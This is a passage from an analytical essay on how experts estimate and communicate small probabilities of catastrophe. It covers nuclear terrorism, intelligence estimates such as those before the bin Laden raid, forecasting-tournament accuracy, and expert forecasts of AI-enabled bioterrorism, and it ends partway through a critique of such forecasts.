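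The opposite mistake is to treat an estimate as wrong unless the event happens. The experts Lugar surveyed gave a median chance of 25% that a radioactive "dirty bomb" would affect a major part of a city within five years. With one year left, Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog about nuclear policy, suggested that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for the survey's five-year estimates to be valid. But a 25% estimate leaves a 75% chance of no such attack. Similarly, the absence of a major biological attack within ten years is compatible with the survey's median estimate of 20%, though it refutes, or nearly refutes, the four experts who said 97% or more.

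Years without an attack count against very high estimates sooner than against low ones. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin told a congressional hearing that the chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion in the next year was 20%, or perhaps 10%. Arms Control Wonk (2007) replied that 20% a year compounds to nearly 90% over ten years, and suggested a figure about ten times lower. If the risk had stayed at 20% a year, the chance of 19 years without such an explosion would have been only 1.4%, compared with 68% at 2% a year. The record therefore favours the lower rate by nearly 50 to 1. However, Garwin's estimate covered only the following year, and even at 20% there was an 80% chance that no explosion would occur in that year.

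The choice of years also matters. Bunn argues that before the late 1980s there were probably no groups with both the wish and the ability to attempt nuclear terrorism, so the lack of attacks in those decades is not evidence about the risk from groups that have both. Mueller instead examines past predictions, quoting warnings from 1946 and the early 1970s that resemble the later ones. This is evidence that experts in this field tend to overestimate the danger, regardless of what the groups were doing.

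Near misses can add to such a record, as the eroded seals did for the Shuttle. For nuclear war, the engineer Martin Hellman points to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy later put the odds that the crisis would have led to war at between one in three and even.

The same idea tests Bunn's example more severely when applied to acquisitions instead of explosions. His inputs imply about 12 serious attempts in two decades, each with a 20% chance of obtaining a weapon or enough material for one. Two or three groups should therefore have succeeded, but no such case has become public. If every success became known, the chance of seeing none would be about 7%, which favours a near-zero acquisition rate over Bunn's by more than 14 to 1. If only half became known, the chance would be 28%, and the ratio would fall to between 3 and 4 to 1. Bunn warns that the competent thieves may be the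 ones nobody catches, so the strength of this evidence depends on a detection rate that nobody has measured.

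## Verbal and numerical estimates before the 2011 bin Laden raid

Bunn and Mueller knew how far apart they were, but people who describe a risk in words may not notice that they disagree. Sherman Kent discovered this in 1951, when he was on the board that issued the US government's national intelligence estimates. The board had just warned that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalls that a State Department official asked him what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

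Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what chance of an attack they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. This was the board's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether its members had spent five months agreeing on sentences that they each understood differently.

Ten years later, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, to evaluate a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. According to Friedman and colleagues, the chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, thought people would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable and approved the landing, which failed. He might have approved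 it even if he had been told 30%, but he would have known that his advisers expected it to fail.

### Attempts to fix the meaning of words

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give such words agreed meanings. They first attached odds to eleven expressions, then decided that the evidence behind intelligence estimates couldn't support such fine distinctions and cut the list to five.

| Kent's term | Chance | Range |
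|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87% to 99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63% to 87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20% to 40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2% to 12% |

Kent's scale has no term for a chance of 15%, 1% or one in a million. Kent reserved "possible", without any adjective, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. He also saw that a correct term could mislead. A reader who sees "improbable" may dismiss a 30% chance of something grave, even though it deserves attention.

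Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" resisted the scale, and one accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". Kent gave up on an official vocabulary, and according to the CIA's introduction to his essay, his efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail".

His office sometimes had to produce numbers without evidence. It once had to show how a foreign country might divide a hypothetical stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not exist yet. The staff printed a warning in red across the tables in case someone separated them from the text. Lugar's survey figure of 29.2% had no such warning, and later writers repeated it without its qualifications.

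American agencies eventually adopted vocabularies much like Kent's. In 2015 the Director of National Intelligence divided the probability scale into seven steps, with "even chance" covering 45% to 55%. The same year, the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. The National Intelligence Council had earlier explained that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend".

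Better definitions of probability terms can reduce the confusion without numbers. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) based their vocabularies on evidence of what people understand by each term. Readers understood these vocabularies better than the official lists of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the National Intelligence Council and British defence intelligence.

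This kind of vocabulary is least useful for very small probabilities. "Remote" could mean one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a million. A policymaker who reads it as 0% to 10% and takes the midpoint will act on 5%, which is 50,000 times too high if the writer meant one in a million. AI developers face the same problem when they describe an unacceptable risk in words.

### What Obama's advisers told him

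In spring 2011, the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Its officers had found the compound by following a man they believed had once been bin Laden's courier. The man had said in a phone call that he was "with the same people as before", which suggested he was working for al-Qaeda again. But the compound could also have belonged to another terrorist, a drug dealer or some other wealthy recluse.

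*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) uses journalists' accounts to reconstruct the estimates President Obama heard. The head of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was at the compound at 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most people said about 80%, and a few said 40% or 30%. The lowest figure came from a "Red Team" of analysts told to question the evidence.

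Obama later complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and that the probabilities "disguised uncertainty" instead of giving him useful information. Friedman and Zeckhauser write that he settled on odds of about 50/50. He ordered the raid, and American forces found bin Laden in the compound and killed him.

The numbers showed Obama that his advisers disagreed, whereas Kent's board had not noticed its own disagreement. They also led to an explanation from Morell, who said the advisers had all seen the same intelligence and differed because of their past experience. Taking part in the debate over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction had made him wary of drawing conclusions from partial evidence. But the advisers did not give Obama a way to turn four or five numbers into one judgment.

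### Turning the spread into one estimate

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities always implies a single one. Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red marble from one of two urns. One holds 40% red marbles and the other 80%. If you are equally likely to pick either urn, your chance of winning is 60%. If you have reason to think you are twice as likely to have picked the 80% urn, the chance is 67%. Similarly, an adviser who considers estimates of 40% and 80% equally credible should act as if the chance were 60%. If he acts on a lower figure, he is giving the low estimate more weight than he says it deserves.

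The average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%, well above 50/50. Friedman and Zeckhauser would give the Red Team's estimate less weight, because its members had orders to be sceptical. Dropping it raises the average to 78%. Weighting each estimate by the number of people who gave it would also move the average towards 80%, the most common answer. In a radio interview published by WUSF (2014), Friedman said that Obama had implicitly given the most weight to the least credible estimates.

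John Kay disputes that Obama made this mistake. In *The Point Of Probabilities*, he thinks Obama's later remarks show that Obama did not conclude the odds were 50/50. In Kay's account, Obama had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was in the compound, and the percentages obscured this. Friedman and Zeckhauser can reply that ordering a raid only makes sense if the chance of success is high enough to justify the risk, so Obama must have made that judgment, even if he never put a number on it. But if he would have ordered the raid at any probability above, say, 40%, then whether the probability was 50% or 69% made no difference to his choice.

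The outcome cannot settle whose estimate was right, because finding bin Laden in the compound favours 69% over 50% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.4 to 1.

Averaging also works only if everyone has the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who both initially give a country a 5% chance of attacking its neighbour. One learns that it is secretly importing arms and raises her estimate to 30%. The other learns that its air force is holding unannounced exercises and raises his to 40%. The average is 35%, but someone who knew both facts should give a higher estimate than either analyst, about 84% if the facts are independent pieces of evidence.

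When estimates differ by orders of magnitude, as they do for nuclear terrorism, the combined estimate depends almost entirely on how much weight the highest one gets. The average of Bunn's 29% per decade and Mueller's 1 in 175,000 is 14.5%, which is half of Bunn's figure and about 25,000 times Mueller's. An official who thinks Mueller is almost certainly right, and gives Bunn's figure a weight of only 2%, still gets a risk of about 0.6%, which is above the 0.5% at which the $1 billion security programme pays for itself. This reasoning is sound, but it lets one pessimist with little credibility decide the matter, and gives analysts a reason to exaggerate. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that analysts already have this incentive, and suggest that the CIA team leader may have said 95% to persuade Obama to act. They want analysts to judge one another's credibility before the numbers reach a president,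 who is less able to do it.

### Likelihood and confidence

The spread of estimates mixed two kinds of information, likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true, and confidence is how good the basis for that estimate is. Most people would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, with high confidence. They might also say 50% for a coin bent in an unknown direction, but with low confidence. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser observe that analysts and decision makers often struggle to define confidence.

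Intelligence reports often conflate the likelihood of a claim with analysts' confidence in their judgment. A 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US election stated that President Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" in this judgment, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". The report explained the official terms for likelihood but used none of them in its main judgments. Readers could not tell whether the National Security Agency considered the claim less likely or just had weaker sources.

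For a single bet on heads, the bent coin is as good as the fair one. Most people still prefer known odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this a mistake, because people who pay extra to avoid the bent coin do so whether they are betting on heads or tails, and heads and tails can't both have a chance below 50%. But it can be reasonable to want more than a high probability. A jury should not convict someone merely because he is probably guilty. It also needs reliable evidence, and one could argue that a government does too before it uses force.

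Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts express confidence by saying how far new information might move their estimate within a given time. They call this the estimate's responsiveness. In their example, analysts in April 2011 put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 70%, but their estimate a month later could vary in one of three ways.

| Situation | Possible estimates a month later |
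|---|---|
| Analysts have exhausted their sources | 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally likely |
| Small changes are likely | 80% (3 chances in 4), 50% (1 in 5) or 0% (1 in 20) |
| Decisive evidence may arrive | 70% (1 chance in 2), 100% (35 in 100) or 0% (15 in 100) |

Suppose a president would order the raid at any probability above 55%. If analysts have exhausted their sources, waiting can't change his decision. If decisive evidence may still arrive, there is a 15% chance that waiting will keep him from raiding the wrong house, which he has to weigh against the danger that bin Laden notices the surveillance and leaves. Analysts could report "low confidence" in either situation, so the phrase doesn't help him choose.

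The possible future estimates in each row average 70%, as they must, because analysts who expect their estimate to rise over the next month should raise it now.

The same applies to novel risks. A regulator told that a risk is 1% would want to know whether any affordable study could change that estimate. If an experiment has a one in ten chance of raising the estimate to 10% and will otherwise lower it to zero, she has good reason to wait for the result.

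A single estimate is enough for one yes-or-no question, but Friedman and Zeckhauser say that analysts should keep the full range when they estimate a quantity, such as the number of casualties. A range also matters when the same danger recurs. Suppose the yearly chance of some attack is either 0% or 20%, and both are equally credible. For one year, this is the same as a 10% chance. Over ten years, the chance of at least one attack is either zero or 89%, which averages 45%, while a steady 10% a year would give 65%. An analyst who reports only the 10% therefore leads readers to overestimate the ten-year risk.

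### The accuracy that rounding loses

The bin Laden case is a single event, so it can't show whether numbers are generally better than words. Friedman and colleagues used data from the Good Judgment Project, a research group that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. They studied forecasts on 380 questions by 1,832 volunteers, each of whom had made at least 25 forecasts in a year. The questions included who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election and whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

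Friedman and colleagues scored each forecast by its squared error, known as the Brier score. A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance scores 0.4², or 0.16, if it happens and 0.6², or 0.36, if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The researchers then replaced each number with the midpoint of its verbal category, so every forecast in the "high confidence" range became 83%, and calculated how much worse the scores became. The table shows the average increase in error.

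| Forecasters | Brier score with original numbers | Seven official terms of 2015 | Three confidence levels | Two categories, likely or unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters, the top 2% | 0.093 | 6.1% | 236% | 562% |

Using only two or three categories clearly loses a lot of information. Using the seven official terms causes a consistent but small loss, about 0.001 on the Brier scale for all forecasters together. Friedman and colleagues also found that finer distinctions stopped reliably helping beyond an average of 6.1 categories across questions, close to the seven in official use. For superforecasters, the limit was about 11. The test was deliberately conservative, and more than seven categories helped on 42% of the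 questions.

The percentage losses for superforecasters are so large partly because their forecasts were so good. A forecaster who gives 2% to something that doesn't happen has an error of 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to "unlikely", or 25%, raises the error 156-fold, to 0.0625. A few cases like this can greatly raise an average. The median loss for superforecasters was 142% with two categories and 1.7% with the seven official terms. Still, the difference between 2% and 25% could easily change a decision.

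The comparison favors verbal estimates in one respect, because it assumes that everybody reads a term as the midpoint of its official range. Kent's colleagues did not read "serious possibility" that way. The losses in the table come only from rounding, and misunderstanding would add to them.

The data may overstate the value of numerical estimates. All the forecasters had to give percentages, so the data can't show whether having to name a number makes people's judgment worse.

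### How people respond to numbers

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), tested the effects of numerical estimates in preregistered survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. One worry was that numbers would create an illusion of rigour, which they took to mean any of three effects. People given numbers might be more willing to approve risky actions. They might respond more strongly to the estimate, giving more support to an action with a good chance of rescuing hostages and less to one with a high chance of killing bystanders. Or they might be less willing to wait for more information.

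The results contradicted this worry. People who read numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information first than people who read verbal ones. Readers who see an explicit 70% may be more aware of the 30% chance that the judgment is wrong. These were hypothetical decisions in a survey, though, and an official who has spent months on a plan may respond differently.

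When respondents in the experiments made the estimates themselves, they were already inclined to state their judgments with too much certainty, and giving numbers made this worse, especially among those who performed poorly. This false precision comes from the person making the estimate. It doesn't contradict the tournament results, which show that rounding destroys information in numerical estimates from people who practise forecasting. People without such practice can be more overconfident when they use numbers than when they use words.

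Training seems to improve probability estimates. One hour of it raised the tournament forecasters' scores and let them make slightly finer distinctions, while education and mathematical ability added nothing detectable once the analysis allowed for their scores. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied overconfidence among 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Friedman also points out that whether a policy succeeded is often a matter of opinion, which makes it hard to tell whether officials were too optimistic about it. Training exercises avoid this problem by using questions with clear answers, so officials may not improve as much on real decisions.

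### How people respond to stories

Risk reports usually contain both a number and a narrative scenario, and readers differ in how much weight they give each. *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers* (Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters, 2009) reports two studies of people with varying numeracy, or skill with numbers. In one study, outlined in a set of slides by Peters, 58 people read simulated intelligence forecasts of a terrorist attack. Each forecast had a story, a worst case of 1,000 deaths and injuries with $50 million of property damage, and a stated probability of 1%, 5% or 10%.

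The less numerate participants judged the attack about equally likely whichever probability they read, although the highest was ten times the lowest. Their answers depended more on how they saw the evidence in the narrative. Dieckmann and colleagues conclude that the more numerate people are, the more they rely on the stated likelihood rather than the narrative. The sample was small, but 91% were graduate students, so poor education does not explain why the numbers had so little effect.

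This complicates the case for adding a number to a scenario. If a report describes a frightening attack in detail and then puts its probability at 0.1%, some readers will remember only the attack, and it will make little difference to them whether the number is accurate or falsely precise. Relying on the story isn't necessarily irrational, because readers may reasonably doubt where the 0.1% came from, but they can't learn from a vivid story how often such attacks happen.

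### Forecasts near zero

The tournament is the best evidence that numbers improve accuracy, but few of its questions resemble an unprecedented attack. Each question had to be specific enough for judges to decide the answer, and the answer had to be known before the study ended. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. A first attack of its kind might not happen for decades, if ever, and forecasters would get no feedback in the meantime.

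The results for the lowest probabilities are also mixed. Friedman and colleagues took forecasts below about 14% and rounded them to the middle of that range. For superforecasters, the median increase in error was 32%. Friedman said in comments to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains in accuracy from using numbers were especially large for very rare events. But for forecasters as a whole, rounding these low estimates raised the average error by 3.4% and slightly lowered the median. Under a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved their scores by 1.1% on average and 7.5% at the median, evidently because many of them had given estimates too close to zero.

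Even the superforecasters' results provide little information about probabilities as small as those in dispute over nuclear terrorism. The finest scale in the study was whole percentages, and 19% of all forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%. Forecasters who put an event's chance at 1 in 1,000 and at 1 in 100,000 would both have rounded to zero. Even with a finer scale, comparing the accuracy of such forecasts would take a very large number of questions.

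## Forecasts of an epidemic caused with the help of AI

Forecasts of the probability that somebody will use an AI system to start an epidemic are close to zero, and there are no past cases to check them against. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys and forecasting tournaments, published the largest study of expert opinion on the subject, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The study surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

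Experts and generalists estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated how that probability would change if, in early 2026, evaluators obtained each of thirteen hypothetical test results for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a research institute's summary of the forecasts, reports that the median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% if an AI system matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The generalists gave similar answers.

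The fivefold rise doesn't measure uplift alone, because an expert who imagines an AI system passing the test in early 2026 also imagines faster AI progress in general, and may raise her forecast for that reason too. If the same expert holds both forecasts, she can't consistently give an AI system more than a 20% chance of passing the test by then, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%.

An AI system had met the condition before the study came out. Most participants had expected this to happen after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could match the top team by April 2025. An expert who stood by her answers would have had to raise her forecast from 0.3% to 1.5%.

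### The spread behind the median

The error bars around the institute's medians show how much each median might change with another sample of experts, not how far the experts disagree. A second survey by the same institute shows the disagreement better. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people how likely a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was in 2028. The median was again 0.3%. A quarter of the respondents said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, so even the middle half of the answers differed by a factor of up to 200.

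"Human-caused" in that survey covers accidental releases from laboratories as well as attacks, so the 0.3% combines the risks of accidents and misuse. Two people who both answer 0.3% might disagree completely about the risk of a terrorist attack if one of them is mainly worried about accidents.

The second median was 0.3% rather than 1.5%, which is also odd because Active Site, the research nonprofit that prompted the survey, approached the institute only in August 2025, after the first study had reported that AI had passed the test. The respondents may have been different people with different views, or they may have expected better safeguards by 2028. They may have decided that a written test is weak evidence of what people can do in a laboratory, or some may have known the published 0.3% and kept their estimates close to it.

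The first study also asked about safeguards. The experts' median forecast was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus. It fell to 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place: AI companies kept their models closed and guarded them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and major economies made sellers of synthetic genetic material screen customers and orders. In these forecasts, the safeguards together removed about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added.

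This relative estimate could be right even if every expert's forecasts were ten times too high, but it is still a judgment, because nobody has measured how many attackers such screening would stop or how many would find a seller who doesn't screen.

### A model with six factors

The survey asked respondents to estimate the overall risk directly. Luca Righetti, who co-wrote the survey, also built a quantitative causal model of a narrower risk in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI. The model covers only epidemics started deliberately by an individual or a very small group. Righetti estimates five factors that determine the probability of such an epidemic, separately for three kinds of people. He then estimates a sixth factor, the number of deaths. Where AI changes a value, the table shows it before and after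 the change.

| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share whom nobody would catch or stop | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts a year per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
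| Resulting probability per year | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

Each figure in the last row is the product of the figures above it. The figures for the three groups add up to 0.16% without the new AI abilities and 1.14% with them, close to the 0.15% and 1.05% that Righetti obtained by simulation. In his tables, he describes the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped. Elsewhere he calls it the operational success rate, and only that reading roughly reproduces his number of capable people in the AI scenario.

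In the baseline, three-quarters of the risk comes from the biology PhDs, who make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model. With AI, about 60% comes from the science graduates. The 11% figure for graduates comes from the scenario's definition, in which a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of graduates who can make a virus by 10 percentage points. The scenario also requires a panel of experts to rate attack plans made with AI as satisfactory.

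The trial result alone would raise the total only to about 0.47%. The other two-thirds of the increase comes from Righetti's assumptions that AI would also help the other two groups, and that twice as many capable graduates and other people would try because they would expect to succeed. These are reasonable concerns, and he is right that a model without them could greatly underestimate the risk. But a laboratory trial can't measure them, so most of the predicted increase would rest on judgment even if the trial were perfect.

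Righetti considers the evidence best for the number of capable people and the severity of epidemics, and worst for how many people would want to attack and whether their virus would spread. He can estimate severity from records of natural epidemics. To estimate how many people would want to attack, he multiplies millions of capable people by rates such as 0.03 per million. If the true rate is 0.3 per million, the graduates' contribution is ten times higher.

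### Two published versions

GovAI's summary of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives different results from the full report without explanation. The last two rows of the table can be derived from the others.

| | GovAI's summary | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability, baseline | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| Yearly probability with AI | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Deaths per year from the change | about 10,000 | 12,000 |
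| Damage per year | $120 billion | about $100 billion |
| Implied deaths per epidemic | 2 million | 1.3 to 1.4 million |
| Implied value of preventing one death | $12 million | about $8.75 million |

If the 10,000 deaths in the summary are the yearly total rather than the increase, the summary implies 1.7 million deaths per epidemic. Either way, the full report has more frequent but less deadly epidemics than the summary. It also puts a lower value on each life, so its damage figure is smaller even though its death toll is higher.

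The summary's probabilities are the same as the median estimates of eleven reviewers (six specialists and five superforecasters) who worked from an earlier draft of the report in March and April 2025. The summary may therefore contain the author's figures from around that time. If so, the exact match suggests that the reviewers stayed close to the numbers they had been shown. Righetti acknowledges that his review accepted a greater risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has already seen, in exchange for more detailed information.

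The full report's figures are also slightly inconsistent. It lists 2.5 million deaths per epidemic and 2,000 "expected deaths" a year, but 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750. This is probably because 2.5 million is a mean, whereas 2,000 is the median of the simulated results. If those results follow a lognormal distribution with the stated 90% range of 146 to 35,000, their mean is about 8,000. By the same calculation, the mean with AI is nearly 60,000 rather than 14,000. The staff who reviewed WASH-1400 had objected to the same use of medians, and the effect is larger here because the range is wider.

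The change from 0.6% to 1.0% is small compared with the report's 90% range for the AI scenario, which runs from 0.15% to almost 13%. The factor by which AI multiplies the risk rose only from 6 to 7. Because the revised estimate is well within the original range, the revision doesn't in itself show that the model is fragile, though the second digit in "0.15%" means very little. But if a rule set a limit of $100 billion a year, the revision could put the estimate over it, since at $8.75 million per life, 10,000 deaths cost $87.5 billion and 12,000 cost $105 billion.

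We can call the revision a correction only if we know what was wrong before. An analyst who changes a factor because of new data has learned something, but one who just redoes the estimate and gets a different answer may not have. Because the model is explicit, readers can at least ask which factor changed. For example, leaving out the assumption that more people would try to cause an epidemic lowers the result from 1.14% to 0.69%.

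The reviewers' estimates differed more than those in the two versions. For several factors, one reviewer's 90% range didn't overlap with another's, so at least one range was too narrow or the reviewers understood the factor differently. The six specialists' medians rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, a factor of 3 instead of 7. The relative estimate is therefore less certain than the author's two versions suggest.

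### A trial with novices

In the summer of 2025, Active Site tested a version of the factor that Righetti's scenario changes most. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to complete several tasks on their own. Three core tasks together modelled the making of a harmless virus. The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet only and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters.

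Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the result. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, AI would have appeared to help.

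Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. Because the actual rates were much lower, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore added an unplanned analysis that pooled results from all five tasks in the study. It suggested that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People in the AI group also got further through nearly every task. The evidence is consistent with a modest benefit or none, and makes a large one less likely.

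A standard calculation from the counts puts the effect of AI on completing the core tasks between a loss of 10 percentage points and a gain of 7. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably fell short of Righetti's threshold of 10 percentage points under these conditions, although his scenario describes a harder task over three months.

Righetti helped to run this trial too, and wrote about its lessons for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. He warns that such trials may underestimate what AI can do outside them, because many people are slow to learn to use it and others may later build tools that make it more useful. In this trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though images might have helped them troubleshoot. Hong and colleagues too advise against treating their result as a worst case, and newer models have appeared since. The trial's designers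 also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

### Who predicted the result

Parry and colleagues asked their 77 respondents to predict the outcome before anyone knew it. The table gives the median forecasts. The 30 biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups.

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI | AI rate divided by internet rate |
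|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates and the virologists did worst, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for beginners. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The ranking also changes if we compare estimates of uplift. The virologists' estimates of both absolute rates were far too high, but the ratio of their medians was the closest of any group's to the trial's 0.8, and it was even closer to the pooled estimate of 1.42.

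Participants in the earlier survey underestimated how soon AI would match experts on a written test, whereas these respondents overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. The first error would make an epidemic forecast too low, and the second would make it too high. Nobody knows which matters more, so we can't use them to judge whether the 0.3% should be raised or lowered.

### How the epidemic forecasts moved

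Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the trial's result and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the forecasts spanned a range that Parry and colleagues call notably narrower.

The outbreak forecast fell by a third, about what we would expect from people who were learning. Respondents had considered a future trial in which 25% of the AI group succeed, compared with 5% of the internet group. That fivefold uplift roughly doubled their median outbreak forecast, from 0.3% to 0.7%. The AI group's actual success rate was about a fifth of what the median respondent had predicted, so by the same relationship the forecast should have roughly halved.

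The narrowing is harder to interpret, because the respondents saw each other's forecasts as well as the result. If the institute had shown half of them only the result, we could tell how much of the narrowing came from each. The trial could resolve only part of their disagreement, because it measured what novices can do, not how many people want to start an epidemic or how well the authorities would stop them. Suppose that a factor of 5 in the original 200-fold spread came from disagreement about novices, and the rest from these other questions. Even if the trial settled the disagreement about novices, a 40-fold spread should remain. If the spread shrank much further than that, the respondents were probably adjusting their forecasts towards one another's.

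The forecasts of future trials show how strongly a published number influences forecasters. The median respondent predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and the middle half of the answers ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77, only exactly five successes would fall in that range, and the chance of that result would be about 18% even if the true success rate were 7%. Each forecaster was sensible to start from the only available data, but their agreement adds no further evidence, and none of them had seen how the newer models would perform.

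Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described this danger in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), before any of the biorisk surveys. They suggested that published medians would become anchors, so later forecasts might converge without much new evidence. Their example was a 2022 tournament on human extinction, run by the same institute, in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with money as an incentive, and few changed their minds. That result slightly favours learning as the explanation for the biorisk forecasts, because exposure to other people's views had not been enough to produce agreement about extinction, and the biorisk respondents also had a real experimental result.

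### The case against using such forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They don't object to such forecasts as research, and they accept that companies may find them helpful. But in their view, a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the release of open AI models, must justify the restriction to those people, and should not base it on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A probability alone is not enough justification, so the forecaster must be able to defend it to a sceptic.

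They see only three ways to do that. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but extinction through AI has no reference class. The second is to calculate the risk from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often large ones should occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and of how governments will respond to it.

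Such forecasts rest only on the forecaster's own judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the median probability given for human extinction through AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The middle half of the AI experts gave estimates between 0.25% and 12%. A forecaster could still earn trust through a good record on other questions, but skill at predicting elections may not carry over to events of a completely different kind.

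They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has reason to stay well above zero.

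### Two forecasters whom scores can hardly separate

The most original part of their argument is a thought experiment about scoring. Two forecasters, F and G, each predict a different set of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that he never goes below 1%, so he overstates a one-in-a-million chance by a factor of 10,000.

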